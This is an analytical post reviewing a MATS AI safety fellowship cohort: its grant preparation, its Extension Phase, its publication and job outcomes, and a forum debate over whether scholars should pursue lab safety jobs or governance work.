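Scholars became much more confident about applying for grants. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a proposal, but by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. MATS credits the research plan assignment and its workshops.

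Even so, more scholars saw funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end than at the start, and only a weak publication record worried more of them. In the summer cohort, concern about funding had fallen during the program. Rocket and colleagues suggest that fewer winter mentors hired their scholars straight afterward, and that scholars worried less about money at the start because they had just received their stipends. Both explanations are plausible, and better applications also do not increase the amount of money grantmakers have to give.

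According to MATS's retrospective on the Extension Phase, almost all the scholars who stayed on felt that after the first ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was "actually the most valuable part of MATS". Many of the cohort's finished papers therefore probably depended on this second round of grants as well as the $22,400 each place cost.

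### What were scholars doing by late 2024?

About 75% of the Extension scholars published their work in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS gives two accounts of how many passed peer review. In one, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all Extension scholars. In the other, 57% of all Extension scholars published a peer-reviewed paper.

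MATS also asked about jobs roughly five months after the Extension Phase, and 18 people responded, half of those who had taken part.

| Situation in December 2024 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% |
| PhD | 22% |
| Unemployed | 17% |
| Technical AI safety organization | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% |

Most were still in the field, with 61% working full-time on AI safety and another 22% doing some safety work. The categories in the table cover only 15 of the 18 people. MATS says elsewhere that about 17% were at established organizations, which may account for two of the others. The third may be the scholar who co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organization.

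MATS was concerned about the three unemployed scholars and called such cases a partial failure of its preparation for life after the program. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in skills or experience. It planned to offer more career coaching and identify people at risk earlier.

Hiring by leading AI companies was also disappointing. Most scholars wanted to work at one, but MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join one and did. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. Mentors had thought 41% of the scholars they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team if they wanted one, which now looks optimistic.

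The test was unfair, however. Scholars who found jobs in March had little reason to apply for the Extension Phase, so the survey may have missed the quickest successes. The mentors' year also had a couple of months left. On the other hand, people whose careers were going badly may have been less willing to respond.

Other surveys add little about this cohort. MATS's 2024 alumni survey covered the four cohorts before this one. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, but most came from later cohorts, and those with successful careers were more likely to respond. The 18 responses from December 2024 therefore seem to be the best evidence about the winter scholars' careers, despite the small sample.

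### The dispute over lab jobs and governance

Before a career fair during the program, 23 scholars told MATS which organizations they most wanted to meet. Their top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter on MATS's retrospective on the forum LessWrong, Akash, who worked in AI policy, questioned whether these were the best places for most scholars and suggested government AI safety institutes, the testing organization METR, or new projects instead.

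Ryan Kidd replied that scholars wanted to continue the research they had started. About 44% of the cohort's research was on interpretability, and 17% was on overseeing AI systems or controlling them even if they are misaligned. The companies had leading teams in these areas, while new organizations had trouble raising money. Kidd also pointed out that in the survey, scholars named the organizations they thought should come to the fair, not the ones where they intended to work.

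Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended jobs on the companies' safety teams but not on teams that make AI more capable. He argued that whoever builds very powerful AI will need an excellent safety team, and that some research requires access to the most advanced models. He was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations, because it is hard to do well.

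Akash agreed with parts of this but thought it treated the scholars' interests as too fixed. MATS chose the mentors, and the mentors chose the scholars, so a program with more governance mentors would have attracted people with different plans. Akash wanted MATS to become more like the ERA fellowship, where two-thirds of participants were to work on governance, including technical governance. The companies could already attract and pay technical researchers far more easily than governments could.

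Akash was right that the scholars' preferences partly reflected MATS's choices. Kidd's best answer was that MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for the summer 2023 program, but only one was interested. MATS tried again for the winter with little success. Other fellowships were already using many of the available mentors, and some governance researchers may not have wanted to be associated with the Berkeley AI safety scene.

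Kidd conceded that some scholars might want lab jobs partly for the money or status, but he thought most cared mainly about reducing AI risk. He cited mentors' ratings of that commitment, which had a median of 8 out of 10, with 85% of scholars scoring at least 6. A score of 5 described someone who might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

Another commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at these companies or closely with them. Because these mentors had made the career choice in question themselves, the commenter did not find their judgment very reassuring. MATS answered that company mentors gave lower ratings, averaging 7.3 compared with 8.0 from the others. Of the scholars who scored 5 or below, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher. MATS thought company mentors were probably both stricter judges and more likely to have less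 committed scholars. The commenter found the second explanation much more likely.

The ratings cannot settle this, because each mentor rated only their own scholars. To compare the mentors' standards, MATS would have needed mentors from both groups to rate the same scholars. The numbers are also small. If mentors rated the same 56 scholars as in their other assessments, the percentages correspond to five of the eight low scorers and 13 of the other 48. If a few ratings had been different, most of the gap could have disappeared.

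MATS partly agreed with its critics about the balance of research. Rocket and colleagues considered mechanistic interpretability overrepresented. For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44% to 35% of scholars' research and increase oversight and control from 17% to 27%. It also recruited four governance mentors for that summer, but this was still far from the balance Akash wanted.
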